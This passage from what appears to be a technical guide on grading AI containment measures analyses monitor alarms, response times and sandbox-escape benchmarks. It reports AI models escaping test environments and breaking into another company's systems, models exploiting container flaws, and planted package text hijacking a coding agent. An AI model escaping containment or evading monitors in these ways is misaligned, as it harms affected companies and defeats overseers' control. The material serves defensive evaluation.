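Somebody also has to believe an alarm and act on it. In its guidance, the International Atomic Energy Agency calculates the probability of detection by multiplying the chance that a sensor reacts by the chance that somebody correctly assesses the alarm. If a monitor flags 90% of attacks and the person on call takes half of those alarms seriously, the system detects 45% of attacks.

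False alarms reduce the second factor, because people who constantly see them stop paying attention. Requiring two sensors to trigger within *T* minutes of each other before the alarm sounds can reduce false alarms. If the sensors independently give *a* and *b* false alarms an hour, the combination gives (*T*/60) × *a* × *b*. Two sensors with six false alarms an hour each and a one-minute window would produce 0.6 an hour. However, both sensors must then detect a real attack, so two that each detect 90% of attacks will together detect 81% if their misses are independent. Two monitors built on the same AI model may raise false alarms about the same harmless actions, which would remove much of the benefit.

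### OpenAI's response times in 2026

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI published a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a longer technical report in August. Together they give an unusually complete record of how long people took to respond.

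| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw unauthorized communication and internet access by agents | The testing continued |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to a hacking evaluation | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
| July 5 | An alarm followed the failure of an internal service | OpenAI opened a security incident and took the service offline; hacking evaluations resumed on July 7 |
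| July 19 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping the evaluation and linked it to the Hugging Face break-in the next day |

The security incident came about 40 days after the first signs, and OpenAI began shutting down the evaluation nearly eight weeks after those signs. The agents regained internet access on July 8, and the break-in at Hugging Face took place between July 11 and 13. The alarm that ended the evaluation came six days later.

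Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasizes the decision on June 27 to let the evaluation continue. Green points out that OpenAI acted in early July only after the agents' traffic had crashed a service. In the IAEA's terms, the sensor worked on June 27 but the assessment failed, so more sensitive sensors would not have fixed the problem. Hindsight makes the signs look clearer than they were, but OpenAI itself says that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response". If a company's monitoring grade assumes that somebody will respond within an hour, this record is a good reason to ask for evidence.

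OpenAI has since calculated that its current monitoring of models' reasoning, which was not running on these evaluations, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. A day is plenty of time if the team responds within an hour, but eight days passed between the June 27 alarm and the opening of the incident, and a day's warning is useless when the response is that slow.

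OpenAI also now expects responders to the most severe alarms to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule puts an upper limit on the response time if responders follow it, and that limit would be short enough to stop the ordinary intruder in the example but not the faster one. OpenAI says it eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. A grader should time the response in an unannounced exercise, preferably at night or on a weekend, and use the measured time instead of the one in the policy.

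### The odds of success before capture

Alarms also change the arithmetic of repeated attempts. With unlimited attempts and no alarm, an attacker with any constant chance of success will eventually get through. Now suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and independently has a probability *d* of leading to the attacker's capture. The attacker can try again only if neither happens, which has a chance of (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). The chance of succeeding before capture is therefore:

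*p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)) = *p* / (*p* + *d* − *pd*)

An attempt that succeeds and also leads to capture counts as a success, because the damage has already happened.

If *p* is 1% and *d* is 5%, the attacker has a 17% chance of succeeding. But getting caught often means only that the company closes the attacker's account. An attacker who can use ten identities in turn has a 1 − (1 − 0.168)¹⁰, or 84%, chance of succeeding at least once.

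| Success per attempt, *p* | Capture per attempt, *d* | One identity | Ten identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 5% | 17% | 84% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 9% | 62% |
| 1% | 10% | 9% | 62% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 5% | 39% |

Halving the attacker's chance of success, *p*, helps about as much as doubling the chance of capture. Without an alarm, however, halving *p* only delays the attacker. The same filter can therefore add a lot of protection in a monitored product and very little in an unmonitored one.

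Making new identities harder to get may help more than improving the filter. With *p* at 1% and *d* at 5%, four identities give the attacker slightly better than even odds. For a deployed model, a new identity may be just another session. A company that responds to an alarm by ending one session while nine others continue is in the same position as one facing an attacker with ten accounts.

The formula also assumes that capture is immediate. Suppose the attacker makes one attempt a minute and the company takes an hour to close the account after detecting an attack. The attacker gets 60 more attempts, which raises the chance of success for one identity from 17% to 54%. With ten minutes between attempts, the attacker would get six more, and the chance would be about 22%. Rate limits are most useful for reducing the number of attempts between detection and response, and even a limit that an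 attacker could easily outwait can prevent many of them.

Extra steps help for a similar reason, because each one is another chance for somebody to notice the intruder. If every step carries an independent 5% chance of detection, an intruder who must complete 14 steps has about a 51% chance of setting off at least one alarm. Monitoring can therefore restore some value to extra hops, which Anthropic lists among the kinds of friction that have weakened.

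### The case for friction

Friction has had defenders before and since Anthropic's guidance. The subtitle of Redmiles's *Friction Matters* (2024) proposes balancing "the pursuit of perfect protection" with target hardening, a crime-prevention term for making a target harder to attack. Imperfect protection clearly does some good on the internet as a whole. *When does Targeting make sense for an attacker?*, an article from Microsoft, examines why everyone isn't hacked every day when most users neglect even basic defenses. It suggests the reason may be economic. A profit-seeking attacker has no reason to attack someone whose data is worth less than the effort of getting it, so a little friction may protect many people.

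This argument is weaker for containment. It works best when attackers choose among millions of similar victims and don't care which ones. Garcia makes a related objection to relying on deterrence. If a burglar sees a camera and robs the shop down the street instead, the first shop has benefited but society has not. A thief who wants one particular company's source code can't switch to an easier target. AI may also make it profitable to attack people who previously weren't worth the effort.

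Other defenders of friction are mostly trying to prevent mistakes. Distler, Lenzini and colleagues, in *The Framework of Security-Enhancing Friction*, want designers to use friction to help people behave more securely. *In Defense of Friction*, written for software security teams, argues that a pause before a major decision makes people think about its risks. It recommends letting AI agents do the tedious work and keeping people involved in complex or risky projects. This advice is sensible for preventing careless mistakes, but it doesn't justify grading a measure higher against an attacker.

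*Friction as a Network Security Concept* comes closer to the argument from physical protection. It assumes that attackers will get in and examines how far they get before somebody catches them. When an alarm comes before the delay and the response is fast enough, a ten-minute delay can decide whether the attack succeeds. This is the best answer to the view that friction is worthless against AI, though that view is right about friction that nobody monitors.

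A grader can therefore give friction credit for the time it adds between the alarm and the end of the attack, measured at the speed of the adversary described in the written statement. Friction also deserves credit for limiting how many attempts an adversary can make, and how much they can take, before a response. Against a malicious user or an outsider, it may deserve a little more for sending some of them to easier targets. The deployed model has no easier target to move on to, so friction against it deserves credit only for what it adds to the alarm and the response.

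## Revising a grade as AI models improve

A grade can go out of date even if the measure doesn't change, because each grade assumes that the adversary can use certain AI models, and companies release stronger ones every few months. Two tests from 2026 illustrate how quickly a new model can overturn a result.

### SandboxEscapeBench

Marchand and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and AISI, built SandboxEscapeBench to measure how well models escape from containers. Each of its 18 tasks places a model in a container with a planted weakness of a kind security researchers had already documented. The container runs inside a virtual machine, and the model succeeds if it reads a marked file outside the container but inside the virtual machine. A model that escapes the container is still inside the virtual machine, which serves as a second sandbox and has no known flaws.

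An expert sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty, based mainly on how long a security professional who knows container escapes would need and partly on how complex the work is. Two more experts rated the tasks independently. No two experts differed by more than two levels on any task, but each pair agreed exactly on only 9 to 11 of the 18 tasks.

The instructions tell the model to escape but not which weakness to look for. Each of the first nine models had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The models that Marchand and colleagues added later could use 100 million.

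| Level | Tasks | Estimated time for an expert | Claude Opus 4.5 (2.5 million tokens) | Claude Opus 4.6 (100 million) | GPT-5.5 (100 million) | Claude Mythos Preview (100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Under 10 minutes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 3 | 10–30 minutes | 100% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| 3 | 7 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 41% | 69% | 66% | 86% |
| 4 | 2 | 30 minutes to 1 hour | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
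| 5 | 3 | 1–2 hours | 14% | 33% | 47% | 87% |
| All | 18 | | 52% | 66% | 64% | 84% |

Marchand and colleagues first reported no successes at levels 4 and 5. In their revised results, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 2 of 14 attempts at level 5 but still had no successes at level 4.

With only five attempts per task, the confidence intervals are wide. Marchand and colleagues use 95% Wilson intervals. When all *n* attempts fail, the top of that interval is:

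3.84 / (*n* + 3.84)

This gives 43% for five failures and 28% for the ten failures at level 4. A model with a 28% chance of escaping per attempt would have an 81% chance of escaping at least once in five attempts. The first results were therefore compatible with a model that could already escape at level 4 fairly often.

Success also depended on the token budget. Averaged over all the tasks, it rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the budget:

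success rate ≈ *a* + *b* × log₁₀(tokens)

Each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of percentage points. Many attempts cost only around a dollar, so an adversary could easily afford more. This pattern holds on average but may not hold for a particular weakness. On some tasks, nearly all successful attempts used a similar number of tokens, which suggests that a model needs a certain minimum to succeed. Marchand and colleagues warn against treating failure at one budget as proof that a model cannot exploit a weakness.

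Newer models don't always escape more often. GPT-5.2 escaped in 27% of attempts, compared with about half for the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suspect a change in training but couldn't confirm it. In 92% of its failures, GPT-5.2 stopped working before its tokens ran out, and in nearly half of all its attempts it wrote something resembling a refusal. A company that retested its container with GPT-5.2 and saw fewer escapes would have no reason to raise the grade, since an adversary can keep using the older model.

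#### Two months later

Marchand and colleagues had to update the paper within two months of publication because Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once. Its token budget was 40 times that of the original models, so comparing it with Opus 4.5 mixes the effect of a better model with that of more tokens. But more tokens alone can't explain the result, because Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had the same budget and neither solved a level 4 task.

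Mythos Preview still failed in 14 of its 90 attempts, each time after breaking the sandbox so badly that it could no longer do anything. Marchand and colleagues count these as failures because, in real use, a crash would attract attention and stop the agent. That is fair when somebody is watching, but a system that quietly restarts a crashed container would give the model another attempt.

The benchmark has two limits that matter a great deal for grading. Every container had a known flaw that the researchers had put there on purpose. The probability of an escape in real use is roughly:

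chance that the container has such a flaw × chance that the model finds and uses it

SandboxEscapeBench measures only the second factor. If 5% of a company's containers had a flaw of this kind, moving from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview would raise the chance of escaping a randomly chosen container from about 2.6% to 4.2% per attempt. The company could undo that increase by patching its software and checking its settings more carefully, which would reduce the first factor.

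The test also had no monitoring or intrusion detection, so the models did not have to avoid being noticed. Marchand and colleagues say that the results do not measure how likely a break-in would be at a defended company. They still advise developers to assume by default that an ordinary container is insufficient, and they cite British government guidance that recommends a hypervisor as the minimum.

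### The network test of December 2026

The objection about planted flaws doesn't apply to a harder test that the AI Security Institute (AISI) published on December 1. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. The accompanying technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), adds that the design had gone through a security review. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the network took five months to design, build and secure.

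GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, never succeeded. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The 95% Wilson interval for 12 successes in 12 attempts starts at 76%, so the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is too large to be luck.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours and $50 in the headlines were from GPT-6.2 Astra's best run.

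Several conditions made the task easier:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking.
- Automated security software protected the machines, but no person or AI was monitoring the network or responding to attacks.
- One of the built-in Windows protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The systems were missing updates from September 2026 onward.
- A mistake in the setup gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

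Because of that mistake, AISI had run something close to an assumed-breach test, although the models had no passwords. The next version will test the two starting points separately.

According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search. The models had no internet access and no human help. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" and accepts that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

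The $168 price is well within the $1,000 budget of RAND's amateur attacker, but it covers only running the model. An adversary would also need a version without safeguards, and Thesis9 reports that OpenAI offers its more permissive version only to approved security users. A grader should count the difficulty of getting that access separately.

### Success and the capability gap

Neither test measures how much a given improvement in a model changes its chance of success. Researchers have studied this by pitting many models against one another and plotting how the attacker's win rate changes with the gap in ability between attacker and defender.

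Panfilov and colleagues did this for jailbreaks in *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025), with more than 500 pairings of an attacking model and a target model. They measured ability with a general knowledge test. If a model answers a share *s* of the questions correctly, its ability is ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)), and the gap is the attacker's ability minus the target's. The attack success rate follows an S-shaped curve:

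success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* + *b* × gap)))

Here *a* sets the success rate when attacker and target are equally capable, and *b* sets how steeply success rises with the gap. Suppose equals succeed 30% of the time and *b* is 1.5. An attacker one unit ahead of its target would then succeed 66% of the time, and one a unit behind would succeed 9% of the time. Attacks became much less successful once the target was more capable than the attacker.

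Engels, Baek and colleagues studied a related problem in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), where a weaker model supervises a stronger one. They borrowed Elo ratings from chess. If the supervised model's rating exceeds the overseer's by *D* points in a particular oversight game, then:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

The overseer wins half the time when the ratings are equal, but only 9% of the time when it is rated 400 points lower. As a model's general ability increases, its rating in a particular game is flat at first, then rises in a straight line, then flattens again. This is because a model that is too weak for the game gains nothing from a small improvement, and one that has already mastered it has little left to gain.

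Engels and colleagues also calculated how well a chain of overseers would do, each supervising a slightly stronger one. With a gap of 400 points in general ability, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debate game but only 10.0% of the time when the overseer had to find a flaw hidden in code. A grader therefore can't apply a curve from one kind of task to another.

AI control evaluations also let researchers directly study the adversary inside the sandbox. A red team plays an uncooperative model, and the researchers measure how safety changes as that model's ability varies.

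These curves suit measures that depend on a model's judgment, such as a filter or trained refusals. If a company doesn't update its filter as attackers improve, the filter becomes less effective. The curves have little bearing on a missing network path, which doesn't rely on any ability that an attacker could surpass.

### A depreciation rule

For friction, a grader can turn the idea of a widening gap into a rough forecast. If a measure costs *C*₀ to defeat today and that cost halves every *h* months, the cost after *t* months is:

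*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Suppose a measure costs $8,000 to defeat, and that cost halves every five months. In 20 months it halves four times, to $500.

The S-shaped curve gives some reason to expect this form. When success is rare, the curve is nearly exponential, so each extra unit of gap multiplies the success rate by about the same factor. The cost per success is the cost per attempt divided by that rate. If the gap widens by *g* units a month, the cost per success falls exponentially and halves every ln 2 / (*b* × *g*) months. With *b* at 1.5 and *g* at 0.1, it halves every 4.6 months. Once most attempts succeed, the gap matters much less and the cost per success levels off near the cost of a single attempt.

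The rule also gives a date for the next review. If the adversary's budget is *B*, the measure becomes affordable after:

*t* = *h* × log₂(*C*₀ / *B*)

If the cost of defeating a measure halves every 5 months, an adversary with $1,000 could afford to defeat a measure that now costs $8,000 to defeat after three halvings, or 15 months. The grader should revise the grade well before then.

#### Choosing the halving time

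Nobody appears to have measured how quickly containment measures become easier to defeat. The closest available evidence comes from studies of models' time horizons on cyber tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert would need for the tasks that the model can complete with a given reliability.

AISI estimated in February 2026 that the horizon at 80% reliability, with models limited to 2.5 million tokens, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by Lyptus Research, which tested ten professional security experts for comparison. The study found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

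The table treats each doubling time as a halving time for the cost of defeat.

| Source of the estimate | Halving time | Cost of an $8,000 measure after 20 months | Months until it costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | $419 | 14 |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | $703 | 17 |
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | $1,414 | 24 |
| Lyptus Research, since 2019 | 9.8 months | $1,944 | 29 |

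AISI's revision alone brings the review date forward by ten months. The shortest figure is the most sensible starting point, but even that may be too long, because AISI says Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later did significantly better than the trend.

Assuming that an attack's cost halves each time AI models' time horizon doubles is a considerable assumption, because a time horizon measures which tasks a model can finish and doesn't directly measure what they cost. Suppose an attack takes an expert 24 hours at $200 an hour, or $4,800, and the best model can manage three-hour tasks. The horizon needs three doublings, or about 14 months, to reach 24 hours. Until then, the adversary still has to pay the expert for much of the work. After that, the model might do all of it for a few dollars. A smooth curve of falling costs is at best an average over many attacks that become cheap at different times.

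In SandboxEscapeBench, experts expected the level 4 tasks to take no longer than the level 5 tasks, yet models did much worse at level 4. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 47% of attempts at level 5 and none at level 4. Level 4 has only two tasks, so this may be a quirk, but it suggests that the time an expert needs is an unreliable guide to how soon models will defeat a particular measure.

Some costs don't shrink as models improve. If $2,000 of the $8,000 pays for verified accounts that a model can't create, only the other $6,000 shrinks. With a five-month halving time, that $6,000 falls to $375 after 20 months, so the total is $2,375, nearly five times the $500 given by the simple rule. A grader should apply the rule only to the part of the price that falls as models improve, then add the fixed part.

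### Why jumps defeat the forecast

Even with a well-chosen halving time, the rule would have failed badly on the network test. GPT-6.2 Astra was released roughly four months after GPT-5.6 Sol. With a halving time of 4.7 months, a break-in that costs $168 with Astra should have cost about $300 with Sol, but Sol never managed one. Unless AISI gave Sol too few tokens, a break-in with it would have cost far more than $300. Nobody could have calculated *C*₀ from Sol's results, because every attempt failed.

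The change from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra looks much more like ordinary depreciation. Both models succeeded every time, and the median cost fell by 61%. The rule can describe how the cost of an attack falls after a model first carries it out, but it can't predict when that first success will come.

One likely cause of jumps is that attacks have many steps. If a model must complete all 20 steps of an attack, its chance of success is its chance of completing each step, raised to the 20th power.

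| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 20 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A modest-looking improvement in a model's success rate on each step, from 80% to 99%, can turn a long attack that almost always fails into one that usually works. Real models can often retry a failed step, so these numbers are only illustrative.

A new kind of behavior can also cause a jump. AISI says the two GPT-6 models did original security research, forming and testing hypotheses, which it had never seen a model do in its earlier simulated networks. A trend fitted to models that mostly applied known techniques can't predict what happens when a model starts to invent its own.

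How much a new model improves on older ones depends on the test. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security firm that evaluated the model with OpenAI, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still solved none at the top level of difficulty. On another test, the change was from complete failure to complete success. A grader therefore can't assume that a measure has stopped working just because a stronger model exists, or that it still works just because the model's average score rose only moderately.

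The grader can get some warning by recording how far each failed attempt got. A model that completes 2 of 20 steps and one that completes 18 both score zero, but the second is much closer to success. Testing models against weakened copies of the measure also gives warning. If last year's model escaped from two of ten weakened copies and this year's escapes from nine, the real measure deserves a lower grade even though it has not failed yet.

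Testing with the strongest available model can also give early warning of what adversaries who rely on open models will be able to do. AISI found that open models trailed the best models on hacking tasks by about 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in its 2025 evaluations. If the cost of an attack halves every 4.7 months, that lag makes an attack about 1.8 to 2.8 times as expensive for someone limited to open models. A company that tests its sandbox on the day a leading model comes out may therefore have a few months to repair it. It shouldn't count on that, because AISI doesn't know whether open models will match the recent jumps as quickly, and some adversaries will get access to the leading model.

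### Why barriers lose value differently

The depreciation rule doesn't work for a barrier because a barrier has no price to halve. When the assumption behind a barrier fails, the barrier can suddenly lose almost all its value, as happened with the smallest version of HAWK.

A grader can express a barrier's decline as a chance of failure instead of a gradual loss of value. If *r* is the chance that somebody defeats the barrier's underlying assumption in a given month, the chance that it survives *t* months is (1 − *r*)ᵗ. With *r* at an invented 3%, the barrier has a 54% chance of still being intact after 20 months. Friction with a five-month halving time will have lost 94% of its value by then. The average loss on the barrier is 46%, but any one company's barrier will either work fully or have failed.

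The chance of failure isn't constant either. Suppose a new model raises it to 20% a month while it works through flaws that earlier models missed. The barrier then has a 51% chance of lasting three months. If the company finds and repairs the flaws first, the risk may fall again, perhaps below where it started. A repair can restore a barrier completely, but to restore friction after four halvings, the company needs 16 times as much of it.

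How much a new model raises the risk depends on the type of assumption behind the grade. Both 2026 tests mainly targeted assumptions about code and configuration, where a better model helps an adversary most. In the network test, GPT-6 Astra could find flaws that remained after experts had reviewed the design. A measure whose grade depends on correct code needs a new test whenever a notably stronger model appears.

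A missing cable or a withheld credential blocks a better model almost as well as a weaker one, so a change to the installation is a better reason to revise the grade of these measures than a new model is.

### What defenders gain from the same models

Better AI models also help defenders, since a model that can find flaws in a sandbox for an attacker can find them for the company that owns it. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that refuses fewer security requests. If defenders get such models first, they can repair flaws before most attackers can look for them.

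Some measures also improve when the model does. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests of jailbreaks for hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every request that the model doesn't refuse counts as a success, an attacker would need about 12 attempts per success instead of 2.4. That nearly fivefold increase would offset about 11 months of depreciation at a five-month halving time. The figures come from OpenAI's own tests, and an attacker who adapts to the new model might need far fewer attempts.

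The rule can include these gains. If the defender's improvements alone would double the cost of defeat every *d* months, the cost becomes:

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d* − *t*/*h*)

If *h* is 5 months and *d* is 10 months, the $8,000 measure costs $2,000 to defeat after 20 months instead of $500. If *d* is also 5 months, the cost doesn't fall. This fits the capability-gap curves, in which an attacker who improves no faster than the defender gains no advantage.

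Recent evidence from Britain on whether defenders are keeping pace is not very encouraging. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon of the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency, warned in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. Software makers were then issuing patches at record rates, and nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that by late November the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

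The agency said that those attacks exploited no new weaknesses. AI had mainly let attackers work faster, more cheaply and more persistently, partly because capable open models cost so little to run. Those changes make friction less effective and leave companies that haven't installed existing patches more exposed.

A grader should therefore give a measure credit only for improvements that have reached the particular installation. A vendor's patch doesn't protect a container that nobody has updated, and a company still running last year's filter doesn't benefit from the vendor's newer one. If the company can show that it installs updates within a week and retests the measure afterwards, the grader can reasonably use a longer halving time. Without such a record, it is safer to ignore *d* and assume that only the attacker improves.

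## Writing the grade: a coding agent worked through

The company with 200 developers and a coding agent can now combine its findings on a grade card. All of its figures are invented to illustrate the method, and they can't predict how well similar measures would hold in a real installation.

The card's one claim is that an outsider who plants text in a public software package cannot use the agent to get source code out of the company during a session. The adversary statement gives this outsider $10,000 and 500 sessions, up to 50 of them at once. A developer who is leaving for a competitor can already copy the code, so a card for that adversary would give these measures no credit. On a card for the deployed model, the instruction would earn some credit for making a well-meaning model less likely to leave its sandbox.

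The words "during a session" exclude attacks that happen later, when a developer runs files the agent left behind and does so outside the sandbox. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026), which tests defenses for coding agents, reports that a sandbox stopped none of eight such attacks. The company needs a separate grade for that risk. Until it has one, it shouldn't tell customers that its source code cannot leave.

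Six of the seven measures protect every session. The agent's commands run in a container on a server with ordinary internet access, but the container's traffic goes through a proxy that enforces the list of allowed sites. The seventh measure, a virtual machine with no network route to the outside, is a pilot for one team. The program that exchanges text with the model runs outside that machine, and an employee copies in approved software packages.

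The evidence labels come from *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026). Strong evidence includes documented measurements of a tested boundary. Evidence is moderate if the measure is plausible and documented but not fully tested, weak if the evidence is partial or indirect, and absent if nobody has produced the evidence the claim needs. On the card, the label describes the evidence for the type in the column before it, so a grader can have strong evidence that a measure is theater.

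| Measure | Adversary assumed | Type and assumption | Evidence | Price of defeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction not to use the network | Outsider's planted text | Theater | Strong: the agent tried the network in 58 of 200 runs with the instruction and 62 of 200 without it | About $5 |
| Permission prompts | Outsider who has taken over the agent | Weak friction | Moderate: 34 of 40 developers approved a dangerous-looking request in an unannounced exercise | About $6, including the instruction |
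| Rate limit of 1 megabyte a minute per session | Outsider with 50 sessions at once | Friction | Strong: a timed transfer | 8 minutes for all 400 megabytes of code |
| Container | Outsider with a command line inside | Barrier, if its software and settings have no flaw that a commercial AI model can find | Moderate: no escape in 370 counted runs; testers broke nine of ten weakened copies | Not defeated in 360 tester-hours |
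| List of allowed network destinations | The same | Barrier, if no listed site accepts data from strangers and the proxy has no flaw | Absent: the test rules put the proxy off limits | Unknown |
| Virtual machine with no outside route (pilot) | The same | Barrier, if the hypervisor has no flaw that a commercial AI model can find and nobody adds a connection | Moderate: no escape in 300 runs; testers broke eight of ten weakened copies | Not defeated in 288 tester-hours |
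| Credentials that expire after 15 minutes and cover one task | Thief with a copied credential | Barrier after expiry, if every service checks the time and the task | Strong: all 12 services rejected expired and out-of-task credentials | Before expiry, the cost of getting a copy out; afterwards, none known |

| Measure | Dependence on detection | Burden on users | What triggers a new test |
|---|---|---|---|
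| Instruction | None | None | A new deployed model |
| Permission prompts | Partial: a refusal stops one attempt, but only a report stops the next | About 14 working hours a day across the company | A change in which commands need approval |
| Rate limit | Complete | Low | A change in the limit, the number of sessions or the response time |
| Container | Low, though an alarm would reduce the number of attempts | Low | A stronger model, a software update or a changed setting |
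| Allowed destinations | Low | A short wait for each new site | A new site, a new function at a listed site or a change to the proxy |
| Virtual machine | Low | Up to a day's wait for new packages | A stronger model, a hypervisor update or a new connection |
| Credentials | None after expiry; before it, somebody has to notice the theft | Very low | A new service or a longer lifetime |

The prices in the top two rows are based on an assumed cost to the outsider of $1.50 per attempt. At a 29% success rate, each success costs $5.17 with the instruction, compared with $4.84 without it, so the instruction adds 33 cents at most. The rate limit would delay a single session by nearly seven hours, but 50 sessions can share the work and finish well within the security team's measured response time of 45 minutes.

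The credentials may work less well in practice than they appear to on the card. A credential is tiny, so the rate limit barely slows its theft. If the company's code repository accepts connections from the internet, a thief with a fresh credential could download all 400 megabytes in about half a minute on an ordinary connection. The thief is blocked only once the credential expires. Stopping the agent may not help either, because, as OpenAI warns, ending a task might not cancel a credential that another service already holds.

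The assumptions deserve as much care as the test results. *Airlock* (2026), which presents a sandbox for agents, states its assumptions well. It assumes that the adversary has already escaped the inner sandbox and controls the core of the virtual machine's operating system. It excludes physical attacks, failures of the hardware's own protections, and misuse of remote services that the agent has permission to use. A buyer can see from these exclusions that someone else must handle leaks through approved sites.

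### Grading the set

Singh and colleagues propose a weakest-link rule for deciding how much anyone may claim. The grader lists every part of the argument whose failure alone would make the claim false, and gives the claim the lowest label among them:

support for the claim = min(support for each necessary part)

The claim about the coding agent is false if any route by which code could leave is open, so those routes are the necessary parts. Code could leave through the proxy, or after the agent escapes from the container to the server. The outsider has to get past every measure on a route, so each route gets the label of its best-supported barrier. Strong evidence that the instruction is theater doesn't help show that a route is closed.

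| Change | Route through the proxy | Route by escape | Whole claim | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Absent | Moderate | Absent | – |
| A second person approves every prompt | Absent | Moderate | Absent | $347,000 |
| All sessions move to the virtual machine | Removed | Moderate | Moderate | $60,000 |

A second approver would add 14 hours of work a day, which costs about $347,000 a year at $100 an hour. If the two approvers made independent mistakes, the share of harmful requests that get through would fall from 85% to 72%, and the outsider's price would rise from about $6 to about $7. The overall grade wouldn't change because the proxy would still be untested.

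If every session moves to the virtual machine, the argument no longer depends on the proxy. Testing a copy of the proxy might raise the grade for less money, provided the copy withstood the tests. More tests of the container alone would not raise the grade until the company had dealt with the proxy.

Singh and colleagues warn that the minimum isn't a probability of safety, and that strong evidence for every part wouldn't prove that the parts work together. They also insist that nobody may drop a necessary part just because its label is inconvenient.

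### A letter or a profile

A single letter grade is easy to read and to write into a contract, but producing one usually means averaging. If the company gave its six current measures three points for strong evidence, two for moderate and none for absent, the average would be 2.2, slightly better than moderate. The instruction would get the full three points because there is strong evidence that it doesn't work, and the average wouldn't show that the proxy is untested.

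Singh and colleagues prefer words to numbers because a score would suggest more precision than the evidence usually supports. They also keep the whole profile and use the minimum only to limit what a reader may conclude. In one of their examples, an agent completes many tasks in a test environment with imitation websites and tools. The evidence from these tests can be strong because the records are complete and repeatable. But if nobody has shown that permission controls would restrain the agent on real accounts, the claim that it is safe there is graded "absent", however many tasks it completed. A narrower claim about its work in the test environment can still stand.

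A profile is harder to compare across products, especially when each company chooses its own categories. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organization GovAI, sketches composite "safeguard levels" for rating a deployment's protection against different kinds of attacker. GovAI also wants developers to report on each major configuration instead of once per model, because the same model may have different safeguards in different products. The same applies here, since the pilot team and the rest of the company use the same model with different containment measures.

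The best compromise is probably to put one capped label for each named adversary above the full profile. The company could write "absent against a professional outsider" at the top of its card, and readers could find the reason, the proxy, in the table. A letter grade without the profile is good enough for choosing among tools that can do little damage.

### A pass mark or a safety case

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards is a pass/fail test. To pass version 1.0, a developer must use reasonable, up-to-date defenses so that no known or easily found version of the listed jailbreaks reliably gets help with weapons or cyberattacks. Several developers already use the necessary defenses and have described them publicly, so failing is hard to justify.

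Timm and colleagues say that failing the standard guarantees that a model's safeguards fall short of the state of the art, but meeting it doesn't guarantee that the model is secure. A buyer can therefore use the standard to reject products, but not to decide how much to trust those that pass. FAR.AI tests models by sending them messages directly, without tools or a sandbox, so a pass also provides no evidence about a container. A similar minimum standard for coding agents might fail any product that relies on instructions alone to control network access or whose container has a known configuration error.

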